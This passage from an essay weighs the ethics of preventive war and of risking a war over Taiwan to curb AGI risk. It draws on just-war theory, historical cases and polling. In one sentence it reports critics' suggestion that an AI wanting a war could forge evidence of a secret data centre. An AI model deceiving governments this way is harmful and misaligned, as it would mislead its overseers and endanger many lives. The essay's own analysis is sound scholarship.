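Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) remains the standard modern account. As Geo News' *Just war and imperial prerogative* summarises it, a state may go to war only against aggression that has begun or is imminent. A pre-emptive attack can therefore be just, but a preventive war is itself aggression. Walzer allows a first strike even when an attack is not hours away, provided that the enemy shows a clear intent to injure, that it is actively preparing to do so, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger. A reckless AGI project could meet the last two conditions but not the first, because its builders don't intend to hurt anyone.

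David Luban's 2004 essay *Preventive War* rejects Walzer's reasoning but accepts much of his conclusion. Luban thinks the ban on striking first rests more on its usefulness in preventing wars than on the rights of states. He judges a rule by what would happen if every state could follow it, and argues that a general permission for preventive war would make wars too frequent and too routine, because rivals nearly always have some reason to fear each other's future strength.

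A permission to attack dangerous AI projects would have the same fault. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If such a permission gave each of them a 1 percent chance per year of bombing a data centre, the chance of at least one attack within a decade would be about 60 percent. The permission would also cover China. An American project to build AGI first would threaten Beijing at least as much as a Chinese project would threaten Washington, so anyone who thinks fear alone justifies an American strike has to allow a Chinese one.

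Luban's narrower doctrine does allow a state, under certain conditions, to act preventively against a serious threat from a rogue state. He excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions, since including them would justify too many wars. It is unclear whether this excludes AGI, because the developer builds the system deliberately but the escape that makes it so dangerous would be an accident. The doctrine might cover a government that knew of the danger and went ahead anyway, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he did not want. It would be harder to apply to a government that honestly believed its system was safe.

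Shue (2005) reads Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy of striking first, and asks whether that policy made the world safer or more dangerous. Shue later set out his own conditions for what he calls an early military attack. Byrne, reviewing the book in which they appeared, describes these conditions as unrealizable.

It also matters who would die. Defenders are usually thought to be justified in killing an invading soldier because he is taking part in an attack. The technicians and guards at a data centre are not attacking anyone, and may never have heard that their work endangers other people. Even if a warning saved most of them, a war that followed would kill soldiers on both sides who had no part in building AGI.

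The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". McMahan notes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that in the past a threatened state could often wait until it was attacked, because it could still defend itself afterwards. No state could count on that against a hostile superintelligence. This is the best argument for relaxing the Charter's rule for AGI that might escape control, but it depends on showing that the particular project is likely to produce such a system.

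### Allowing it under institutional safeguards

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane think the choice between forbidding preventive force and leaving it to each government is a false one. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argue that it can be justified if the rules make states answer for what they claim. A state that wanted to act would have to:

1. enter into a contract with a diverse group of other states;
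2. present its evidence to the UN Security Council;
3. agree beforehand to let an impartial body judge the action afterwards.

If that body found that the state had exaggerated the threat or used too much force, the state would face sanctions. States that had opposed the action would also face sanctions if their objections proved unfounded. To stop a powerful country from refusing to pay, the scheme could require it to place money in escrow before attacking. If the Security Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would apply similar rules.

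This scheme would answer some of Luban's worry, since leaders would start fewer wars if they expected to be penalized for mistakes. It would also give the target a fair hearing, which a simple ultimatum does not. But it fits the AGI case badly. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council and could veto any action against themselves. Buchanan and Keohane quote the scholar Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, designed to shut the Council down when the great powers are in sharp conflict. Bypassing the Council through a coalition of democracies might work against a small country, but against China it would remove that safeguard in exactly the kind of conflict it was designed for.

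The review afterwards would also have trouble reaching a verdict. Investigators in Iraq could search for chemical weapons and report that there were none. If a coalition bombed a data centre, investigators might recover records of what its owners were training, but they could not establish whether the finished system would have escaped control. The coalition could claim that it had prevented a disaster, and nobody could prove it wrong. It would be better to test the evidence before anyone authorised force, for instance by having safety researchers from several countries examine the claim that a project was dangerous.

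*Striking First* (2003) is more sceptical about legal restraints in general. Its author knew of no case in which international law had stopped a government that had decided to go to war, and thought governments used legal arguments mostly to defend decisions made on other grounds. Buchanan and Keohane could reply that the present rules carry few penalties and that they want to change this. But the strongest states would still have to accept penalties against themselves.

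*Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts* argues that anyone who defends outside intervention in a war between two other states is in effect defending preventive and deterrent force, and in more cases than theorists usually accept. If this is right, the many people who think the United States may help Taiwan if China invades can't reject preventive force entirely, though they can still reject it when the target has attacked nobody.

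### Whether a speculative benefit counts

A war is proportionate only if the harm it prevents is great enough to justify the harm it does. In the running example, the policy averts about 1,333 expected deaths for each one it causes because it raises the chance of war by only 3 percentage points. A state that starts a preventive war makes war certain. Suppose such a war lowered the chance of an AGI catastrophe by the same 0.1 percentage points and so averted 8 million expected deaths. The table uses the same assumed death tolls as before, 200,000 for a conventional war and 100 million for a nuclear one.

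| Chance that the war turns nuclear | Expected war deaths | Expected deaths averted for each one caused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 40 |
| 1% | 1.2 million | 6.7 |
| 5% | 5.19 million | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10.18 million | 0.8 |

The war fails the test if its chance of turning nuclear exceeds about 7.8 percent. The threshold is lower for anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. At a 5 percent chance of nuclear escalation, for example, the war fails if each death it causes counts as 1.6 deaths. Starting a war is therefore far harder to defend than a policy that makes war slightly more likely, even if both would reduce the danger from AGI equally.

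These figures assume that a 0.1-point reduction in risk can count as a benefit. The Catechism of the Catholic Church, as The Daily Signal reports, requires the threatened harm to be grave and certain. Taken literally, that rules out war against any speculative danger, however large. This requirement seems too strict when the danger is extinction. If astronomers estimated a 30 percent chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth, and a hostile government was about to launch a mission that would wreck the only attempt to deflect it, few people would insist on certainty before stopping the launch.

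It is more reasonable to count the benefit in proportion to its probability. For a strike on an AI project, the expected benefit is the number of deaths feared multiplied by the chance that the project would cause them, the chance that the strike would stop it, and the chance that nobody else would soon build the same thing. If those chances are 5, 50 and 10 percent, the strike lowers the risk of extinction by 0.25 of a percentage point. An analyst should apply each discount only once. If the 0.1 point in the running example already allows for failure, discounting it again for failure would understate the policy's benefit.

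But discounting by probability isn't enough when the government that wants the war also estimates the probability. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, treats what a state knows as central to whether it may fight. A sensible rule would count a speculative benefit only to the extent that people outside the government could check the evidence for it, and would discount it further for the chance that the argument is unsound. Under this rule, forecasts of AI risk would count in part, because many independent experts have made them, but an intelligence agency's secret finding that a rival was a month from superintelligence would not count.

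It also matters when the war would end. *Unsatisfying Wars*, by Blum and Luban, begins with President George W. Bush's pledge that the war on terror would not end until every terrorist group of global reach had been "found, stopped and defeated". No state can reduce such a risk to zero. Knowledge of how to build AGI would survive any bombing, so a government that fought until the danger was gone could fight forever. The draft treaty requires force to stop once the threat has been removed, but this limits the war only if there is some definition of acceptable risk.

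### The Soviet Union in the 1940s

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some people wanted it to use that advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Historians disagree about how far Russell meant to go. In much of what he wrote, he called for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, which is close to what Yudkowsky proposes for AI.

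Fear of a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was reasonable. Stalin had killed millions of his own people and was imposing communist governments across eastern Europe, and with nuclear weapons he might have gone on to conquer more of the continent or start a far worse war. But a preventive war would have killed civilians on a vast scale. In 1949 an American military committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people. The committee did not think the attacks alone would make Moscow surrender, so the plan would also have failed the test of likely success.

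The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949, built tens of thousands more, and collapsed in 1991 without having used one in war. In the early 1960s the United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme and again decided against it, and China has never used a nuclear weapon either. The people who called for war were wrong to think that only war could prevent a catastrophe.

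They may have been right about the danger. The two sides came close to nuclear war more than once, above all in the Cuban missile crisis, and a slightly different decision might have made Russell look wise. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. If it does, having let other countries arm will prove much more harmful than it looks today.

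The case is also a better guide to a rival's AGI than to an AGI that nobody controls. Soviet leaders didn't use their weapons partly because they expected retaliation. A government with a powerful AI might hold back for the same reason, but an AI that had escaped its owners might have no cities to retaliate against.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might obtain a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to even a 1 percent chance of this as though it were certain. The idea became known as the one percent doctrine.

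The doctrine of treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty is plainly mistaken as a rule for comparing harms. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people, and a war that would prevent it would kill 200,000. The war would avert 5,000 expected deaths and kill 40 times that many people. Someone who treats the attack as certain will believe that the war saves 300,000 people on balance. Proportionality requires discounting a harm by its probability, and the doctrine removes that discount only for the danger that the government already wants to fight. A consistent official would also have to treat a 1 percent chance that the war would go disastrously wrong as a certainty.

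The Bush administration justified the March 2003 invasion of Iraq chiefly by claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had returned four months earlier, had found no stockpiles and wanted more time, so the war was hardly a last resort. Nine months after the invasion, Buchanan and Keohane noted that the United States had still not shown that Iraq had the weapons, or even that there had been good reason to think so. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) confirms that searchers found no active nuclear programme and no stocks of biological or chemical weapons.

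The invasion and the years of fighting that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. Iraq Body Count, a project that records reported deaths, has documented around 200,000 violent civilian deaths. A household survey published in 2013 estimated that the war had caused roughly half a million deaths by mid-2011, including deaths from indirect causes such as failing health care. The documented civilian deaths alone roughly equal the death toll of the war in the running example.

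The war may also have made it harder to deal with more serious threats. *The Future of Preemption* judged that the failure in Iraq had made agreement on another preventive war almost impossible, and that Washington had turned to conciliation with Iran and North Korea. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon the following year. If a coalition bombed a data centre and investigators found nothing dangerous there, governments might be slow to believe the next warning about AGI, even a sound one. Critics of Yudkowsky have also pointed out that an AI that wanted to start a war could forge evidence of a secret data centre.

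Israel's attack on Osirak, the precedent Yudkowsky prefers, is more ambiguous. He thinks that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by starting a larger, secret programme, which international inspectors dismantled only after the Gulf War. Neither the raid nor Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 led to a wider war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

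### Drawing lessons from two cases

The feared disaster did not happen in either the Soviet or the Iraqi case, but that is weak evidence that such fears are usually exaggerated. If each disaster had had a one in three chance of happening, the chance of avoiding both would still have been 44 percent. People also tend to remember these two cases because the advocates of war looked wrong in hindsight. In the 1930s, the mistake was waiting too long. Buchanan and Keohane observe that Britain and France had better grounds to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then stopping it meant far greater losses. And there can be no historical record of restraint leading to human extinction, since nobody would have survived to write it.

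Iraq is better evidence about how governments reach such decisions. The United States, a rich democracy with large intelligence agencies, persuaded itself that a threat was real, went to war before the inspectors had finished, and badly underestimated the cost. Nothing about AGI would make those errors less likely. Inspectors can look for a physical weapons stockpile, but specialists with full access to an AI system can still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Supporters of an airstrike should therefore be able to say what evidence would persuade them to call it off, and give outsiders time to look for that evidence, before asking anyone to accept the strike.

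## What officials owe the people whose lives they put at risk

American voters could remove a president whose AGI policy led to a war over Taiwan, but most of the people likely to die in that war live in Taiwan, China and Japan and have no vote in American elections. The same is true of most of the people the policy is meant to protect. About 340 million of the world's 8 billion people live in the United States, so roughly 96 percent of the people an extinction would kill live elsewhere.

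### Consent and authority

People usually have to ask before exposing someone else to danger. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh discuss a lead hiker who must decide in bad weather whether to keep climbing. The hiker can't consult the others on the rope, and a few of them would rather go down. Most people think the hiker should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the natural explanation is a duty not to impose significant risks of harm on people who haven't agreed to them. They don't claim that this duty exists, but it would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a willing patient.

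A government can't get this kind of agreement from everyone its AGI policy affects. Doing nothing doesn't have everyone's agreement either, since companies would go on building AGI without asking the rest of the world. A rule requiring unanimous consent would therefore forbid every option.

Taiwan's elected government could accept the risk on its citizens' behalf, as governments do when they join alliances. That would count for a lot, though less for conscripts than for volunteers. But it can't consent for Japanese families near American bases or for Chinese soldiers, whose own leaders have never faced a free election.

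A typical Taiwanese civilian could understand the numbers and still reasonably refuse the policy, though its supporters might say she would agree. In the running example, the policy makes her safer overall only if Washington is roughly right about how much it lowers AGI risk. If she thinks the reduction is smaller than the 0.0065 points the policy adds to her risk of dying in a war, she has good reason to refuse, and she may reasonably distrust an estimate from the government that wants the policy.

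Some philosophers think everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, who is sympathetic to the idea, pointed out in 2007 that it would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. It would also do little to protect Taiwan, which has 0.3 percent of the world's population. If everybody voted for their own safety, the other 99.7 percent could approve the policy no matter what it did to the island. A small group that bears most of a danger needs some limit on what a majority may impose on it, as well as a vote.

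### Citizens and foreigners

Officials have special duties to their own citizens, who elect them and pay their salaries. The table shows how the running example would change if each government counted only its own people. It treats every loss and casualty in the German Marshall Fund's invasion scenario as a death.

| Country | War deaths | Expected deaths the policy adds | Fall in AGI risk needed to break even |
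|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,500 | 45 | 0.00004 points |
| United States | 6,000 | 180 | 0.00005 points |
| China | 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.0002 points |
| Taiwan | 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.013 points |

If the policy lowers AGI risk by 0.1 percentage points, it passes for all four. But Taiwan needs a reduction about 250 times as large as the United States does. If the true figure is 0.01 points, the policy would, in expectation, save 34,000 American lives and lose 180, but save 2,300 Taiwanese lives and lose 3,000. The two governments could then reach opposite verdicts even if each did its duty to its own citizens.

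States owe their own citizens more help than they owe foreigners, but in some ways they must be more careful about harming foreigners. In a 1988 article, Goodin observed that a state may conscript its own citizens and take their land for a road, but may not do either to foreigners. Special duties to citizens therefore don't just mean that citizens count for more. Goodin explains special duties as a way of dividing up duties that everyone owes to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. On his view, an American president may protect Americans first, but this doesn't permit shifting danger from them onto the Taiwanese.

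If Washington increases the danger to Taiwan, it probably owes the island more than it has promised. American policy is deliberately vague about whether US forces would fight. In December 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego told a defence forum that outsiders would find it hard to complete a rescue unless the Taiwanese showed the same will to resist as the Ukrainians. That is reasonable to tell an ally in ordinary circumstances, but it would be much harder to defend if an American AI policy had helped to bring on the invasion.

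### What people tell pollsters

Americans seem more willing than the Taiwanese to risk war over Taiwan. In *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, Kafura, Jin and colleagues compare surveys of both publics from the summer of 2025. In these surveys, 35 percent of Americans wanted Taiwan to move toward independence even if this might provoke a war with China. Only 16 percent of Taiwanese agreed, and 73 percent preferred the status quo.

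Even so, many Taiwanese say they would fight if China attacked. Lee (2026), in *Does Taiwan Have the Will to Defend Itself?*, describes a January 2026 survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. Just over half of respondents were moderately or very willing to resist a Chinese attack "at all cost", and about 59 percent were when the question assumed that America would not help. Lee accepts that people may exaggerate their courage to an interviewer, and Stanford FSI's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* adds that willingness to fight varies with age and with how pollsters frame the question. But 87.7 percent of Lee's respondents wanted to keep the status quo at least for now, and being willing to fight if attacked is very different from agreeing to a foreign policy that makes an attack more likely.

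The Taiwanese also have mixed feelings about the United States. The Taipei Times reported that the share who regard it as credible fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2026. In a poll on how best to keep the island safe, self-reliance was the most popular answer (Zhang 2026, *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US*). Yet in 2025, 76 percent wanted the United States to commit to defending them.

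American support for defending Taiwan depends heavily on how the question is worded. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 38 percent of Americans in July 2026 favoured using US troops if China invaded Taiwan, down from 52 percent in 2021. In the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) that November, 73 percent said the United States should be willing to use force to defend Taiwan, according to *73%美國民意挺武力護台* (2026) by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. The gap isn't surprising, since it is easier to endorse a willingness to use force than to send troops, but it means an official could claim a mandate for either policy. The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy* reports that, in the same Reagan survey, the share of Americans who named China as the greatest threat to their country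 fell from 48 to 36 percent in a year.

Americans are wary of AI too. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Only 5 percent wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions may have skewed the results, but the margin is very wide.

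These results don't show whether people would accept a higher risk of war in return for a lower risk from AI. An ordinary poll might not help much, since people are poor at telling small probabilities apart. Officials could get a more useful answer by giving a few hundred randomly chosen citizens in Taiwan, Japan and the United States several days and access to experts who disagree.

### Choosing for people whose attitude is unknown

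Lara Buchak, whose rule lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes, also proposes a principle for choosing on someone else's behalf. Under this principle, officials who know a person's attitude to risk should act on it. If they don't know it, they should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. Mogensen reports her example of an acquaintance who is in pain from either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle very painful, while ice would leave some pain in both cases. Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless the injury is very likely to be a spasm, because we have no reason to think the person would accept the gamble.

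This principle doesn't rule out gambling with Taiwanese lives. If a civilian cares only whether she survives, her attitude to risk makes no difference, because under Buchak's rule everyone prefers the option with the higher chance of survival. Her attitude matters only when there are possible outcomes between dying and living in peace, such as living through a war and the occupation that follows.

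Suppose she has 40 years left to live. As in the earlier example, war and an AGI catastrophe each have a 5 percent chance without the policy, which raises the chance of war to 8 percent and lowers the chance of an AGI catastrophe to 4.9 percent. If we ignore the small chance that the war kills her, she breaks even on average when living through it is as bad for her as losing 16 months of life, a thirtieth of what she has left. If she squares probabilities, as Buchak's rule permits, the break-even loss is 17 months, and at the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable it is 18.

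Many people would think conquest worse than dying 18 months early, since it could last the rest of their lives. The policy would make these people worse off, whatever their attitude to risk. Comparisons that count only deaths leave this out, and officials in Washington can't correct those comparisons without asking the Taiwanese what they would lose in a war.

Mogensen's main objection to Buchak's principle concerns groups. Suppose that two people each have a welfare of 5. An official could instead flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Their total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11. But if both square probabilities, each values the coin flip at

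0.5² × 11 = 2.75,

so the sum of their own valuations falls from 10 to 5.5. An official who respects each person's caution must refuse the flip and choose a smaller total for certain.

Someone might prefer 5 each simply because it is more equal, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give an example that avoids this reply. Under one policy, Ann is sure of a small benefit and Bob has a 1 percent chance of a large one. Under another, Ann has a 98 percent chance of the small benefit and a 1 percent chance of the large one, while Bob has a 2 percent chance of the small one. Buchak's rule allows both of them to prefer the first policy. But the chances can be linked so that, whatever happens, the two policies result in the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial official who cared only about outcomes would have no reason to prefer either.

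Mogensen concludes that the principle belongs to a morality that requires us to justify decisions to each person and doesn't fit one that judges only results. This seems right, and it limits how officials can use the principle. They can't defend the policy by the total number of lives it is expected to save and then appeal to individual caution when that total counts against it.

The principle also gives little guidance about future generations, though Buchak applies it to them. A person's prospects are hard to define if she never exists in some outcomes. Mogensen considers solving this problem by evaluating each possible population separately, but shows that this can give badly wrong results. In his example, adding one person with a life worth living lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.55, although nobody else's life changes.

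Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone other than an elected representative or legal proxy should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. That exception is awkward for AGI policy, because it gives an American president reason to respect the caution of a voter in Ohio, who faces almost no danger from a war, but much less reason to respect the caution of a family in Taipei.

### Dirty hands

Even if the policy is justified, the officials who adopt it may do something wrong. Michael Walzer discussed this possibility in a 1973 essay on "dirty hands". In his example, a newly elected leader believes that torture is always wrong but orders a captured rebel tortured to find out where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the decision may be right and the leader still guilty. We should want leaders who feel such guilt, because they will break moral rules only when they must.

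Walzer also wanted leaders to face some penalty for what they had done, but he saw that usually nobody imposes one. That problem is worse when the wrong is imposing a risk. In the running example, the policy has a 3 percent chance of causing a war. The officials who gambled with Taiwan will look like criminals if war comes and sensible if it doesn't, though their decision and their evidence are the same either way. It would be fairer to judge officials by how they reached the decision, because judging them only by what happened would reward most reckless officials and punish a few careful ones.

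In a 1919 lecture, "Politics as a Vocation", Max Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction, under which people do what is right and leave the results to God, from an ethic of responsibility, under which they answer for the foreseeable consequences. He thought anyone who takes up political power, which rests on force, has to accept the second. An official who accepts it must answer for a foreseeable invasion, even though Beijing would have ordered it, and equally for an AGI catastrophe that the official could have helped to prevent. Weber didn't think calculating consequences was enough, and he admired a mature leader who at some point refuses to go further.

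Goodin argues in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that reasoning by consequences can be cold in a friend but is appropriate in an official, such as a transport minister deciding where to put crash barriers. Private people know enough about their friends and relatives to respond to each one's needs, while officials mostly know averages and make rules for large numbers of strangers. Goodin also expects officials to defend their policies in public, which rules out an elite that quietly sacrifices people for their own good.

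His argument is persuasive for road safety, where officials can calculate averages from decades of accident records. It is weaker for AGI policy because no such records exist and because officials know something about the individuals involved, such as which soldiers would defend the beaches. Officials should still think about consequences, but they should be less confident in their estimate of the total than a transport minister can be.

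### Why officials may misjudge the danger

The people who advise governments about AGI often stand to gain from the advice they give. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from subsidies and lighter regulation. Some of these people no doubt believe what they say, but Rendall and colleagues compare them with earlier groups that had privileged information, an interest in confrontation, and a habit of exaggerating foreign threats.

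In the well-known case of the "missile gap", the US Air Force and its supporters in Congress warned in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead. Interested parties can also understate a danger. An AI company that wants to race has a motive to exaggerate China's progress and to play down the risk that its own systems escape control.

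Even honest officials can produce a bad result if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five governments could each take a step that would harm everyone, such as releasing a dangerous AGI or bombing a data centre. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

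1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

If three of the five had to approve the step, the chance would fall below 1 percent. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to AI development, where the least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone. A treaty that every government must approve has the opposite weakness, because any one of them can block it by mistake. Together, these weaknesses are a reason to decide by majority, at least among states that trust one another enough to accept the result.

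Rivalry can also make officials willing to accept more danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that the same attitude could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If several powers reasoned this way, the overall risk would be higher than the risk each one accepted. Two projects with independent 10 percent risks would together have a 19 percent chance of at least one disaster.

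The slogan was about a choice that some people might make for themselves, but a 10 percent risk of extinction is a risk to everyone, and much of the world's population might see little difference between an American and a Chinese victory. Even for someone who dreads a Chinese victory, whether racing is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of one. If racing lowers that chance from 60 percent to 30 percent but adds a 10 percent risk of extinction, it is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be at least a third as bad as extinction.

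### The atmosphere and the Cuban missile crisis

Governments have imposed enormous risks on the world before. In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb at Berkeley discussed Edward Teller's idea that the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely. In a later report, Teller and two colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it could produce it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

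Arthur Compton, who ran part of the Manhattan Project, recalled in 1959 that he and his colleagues had agreed to stop if the chance of destroying the world was above about three in a million. Hans Bethe denied that there had been any such probability. With the world's 1945 population, a risk at Compton's limit would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, close to the 6,000 that war adds in the running example. A 10 percent risk of losing control of AI is about 33,000 times the limit. *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, an online critique of *Superintelligence Strategy*, raises the possibility of keeping AI risk near Compton's figure.

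The physicists deserve some credit for taking a strange idea seriously, doing the calculation before the test, and perhaps setting a limit in advance. But they worked in secret, so nobody without a stake in the bomb could check the result. The government also did not warn the people of New Mexico who lived near the test site. In a different calculation, weapons designers later misjudged how one form of lithium would react, and in 1954 the Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. Fallout reached people on the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom had agreed to the risk, and one crew member died.

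In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade to force their removal. His aide Theodore Sorensen wrote that Kennedy later put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the chance of nuclear escalation might have been as high as 1 in 100. The two men were describing slightly different events, but such a wide gap between people handling the same crisis is a reason to be cautious about any official's private sense of the odds.

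It was also unclear what the risk would achieve. On the first day of the crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the group advising Kennedy that he thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all. The military chiefs disagreed. Kennedy's defenders can say that accepting the missiles would have invited a more dangerous challenge, perhaps over Berlin, and that he chose the blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted. That choice mattered a great deal, because the Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about.

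America's allies would have suffered in a war over the Cuban missile crisis, but they had little part in the decision to risk one. When Dean Acheson flew to Paris to brief Charles de Gaulle, the French president said he was being informed rather than consulted, and Acheson agreed. Kennedy later ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The bargain probably saved many Turkish lives, but the Turkish government wasn't told about it or about how much danger Turkey had been in.

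### Duties that officials could carry out

Officials can't obtain everyone's consent, but they can tell people what they are doing and why. They should give a number and a range for how much they think the policy changes each risk compared with a named alternative, because words are too easy to misread. In 1961 the US military chiefs told Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair" chance of success. Kennedy took this as encouragement, but the officer who wrote it later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

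A single number can hide disagreement, so the record should include dissenting estimates. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and the classified report included its reasons, but the public version largely left them out. Officials weighing an AGI policy could publish their staff's highest and lowest estimates without revealing anything secret about how the staff reached them.

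Reviewers from outside the government should check those estimates before the policy takes effect. They would need access to classified evidence and should have no financial interest in AI companies. At least some should be specialists on China rather than on AI, since half of the calculation is about war. Supporters of the policy might object that the AI race doesn't leave months for a review. A fixed deadline of, say, 60 days would answer most of this objection. If officials think the policy can't wait that long, they should be able to explain what would be lost by waiting.

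U.S. officials should tell the Taiwanese and Japanese governments about the policy while it can still be changed. A veto would let a small population block something that might protect 8 billion people, but a briefing alone would only inform them of a decision already made, as Acheson did in Paris. It would be better to answer their objections in writing and give them a right to assistance in reducing the danger. Suppose again that the policy raises the chance of war from 5 to 8 percent. Expected war deaths then rise from 10,000 to 16,000. If shelters, medical supplies and evacuation plans cut the war's toll from 200,000 to 125,000, expected deaths would return to 10,000. The United States could pay for these measures. They would protect civilians better than soldiers, so officials would still owe soldiers something, such as better equipment and secure pensions for their families.

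Washington can hardly ask Chinese citizens for their views, but it owes them something too. The crisis channels, assurances of restraint and face-saving terms discussed earlier would help protect them.

Finally, officials should decide at the start what would make them drop the policy. Otherwise they may keep it for fear that a catastrophe after repeal would be their fault. A law could make the policy lapse after a year unless the legislature renewed it, so that supporters would have to make the case for keeping it. Conditions based on Chinese behaviour are risky, because Beijing could stage military exercises to trigger a repeal. Conditions based on the promised benefit are harder to exploit. For example, if officials justified the policy as a way to give AI companies more time for safety testing, they could commit to ending it if the companies were not using that time to run tests.
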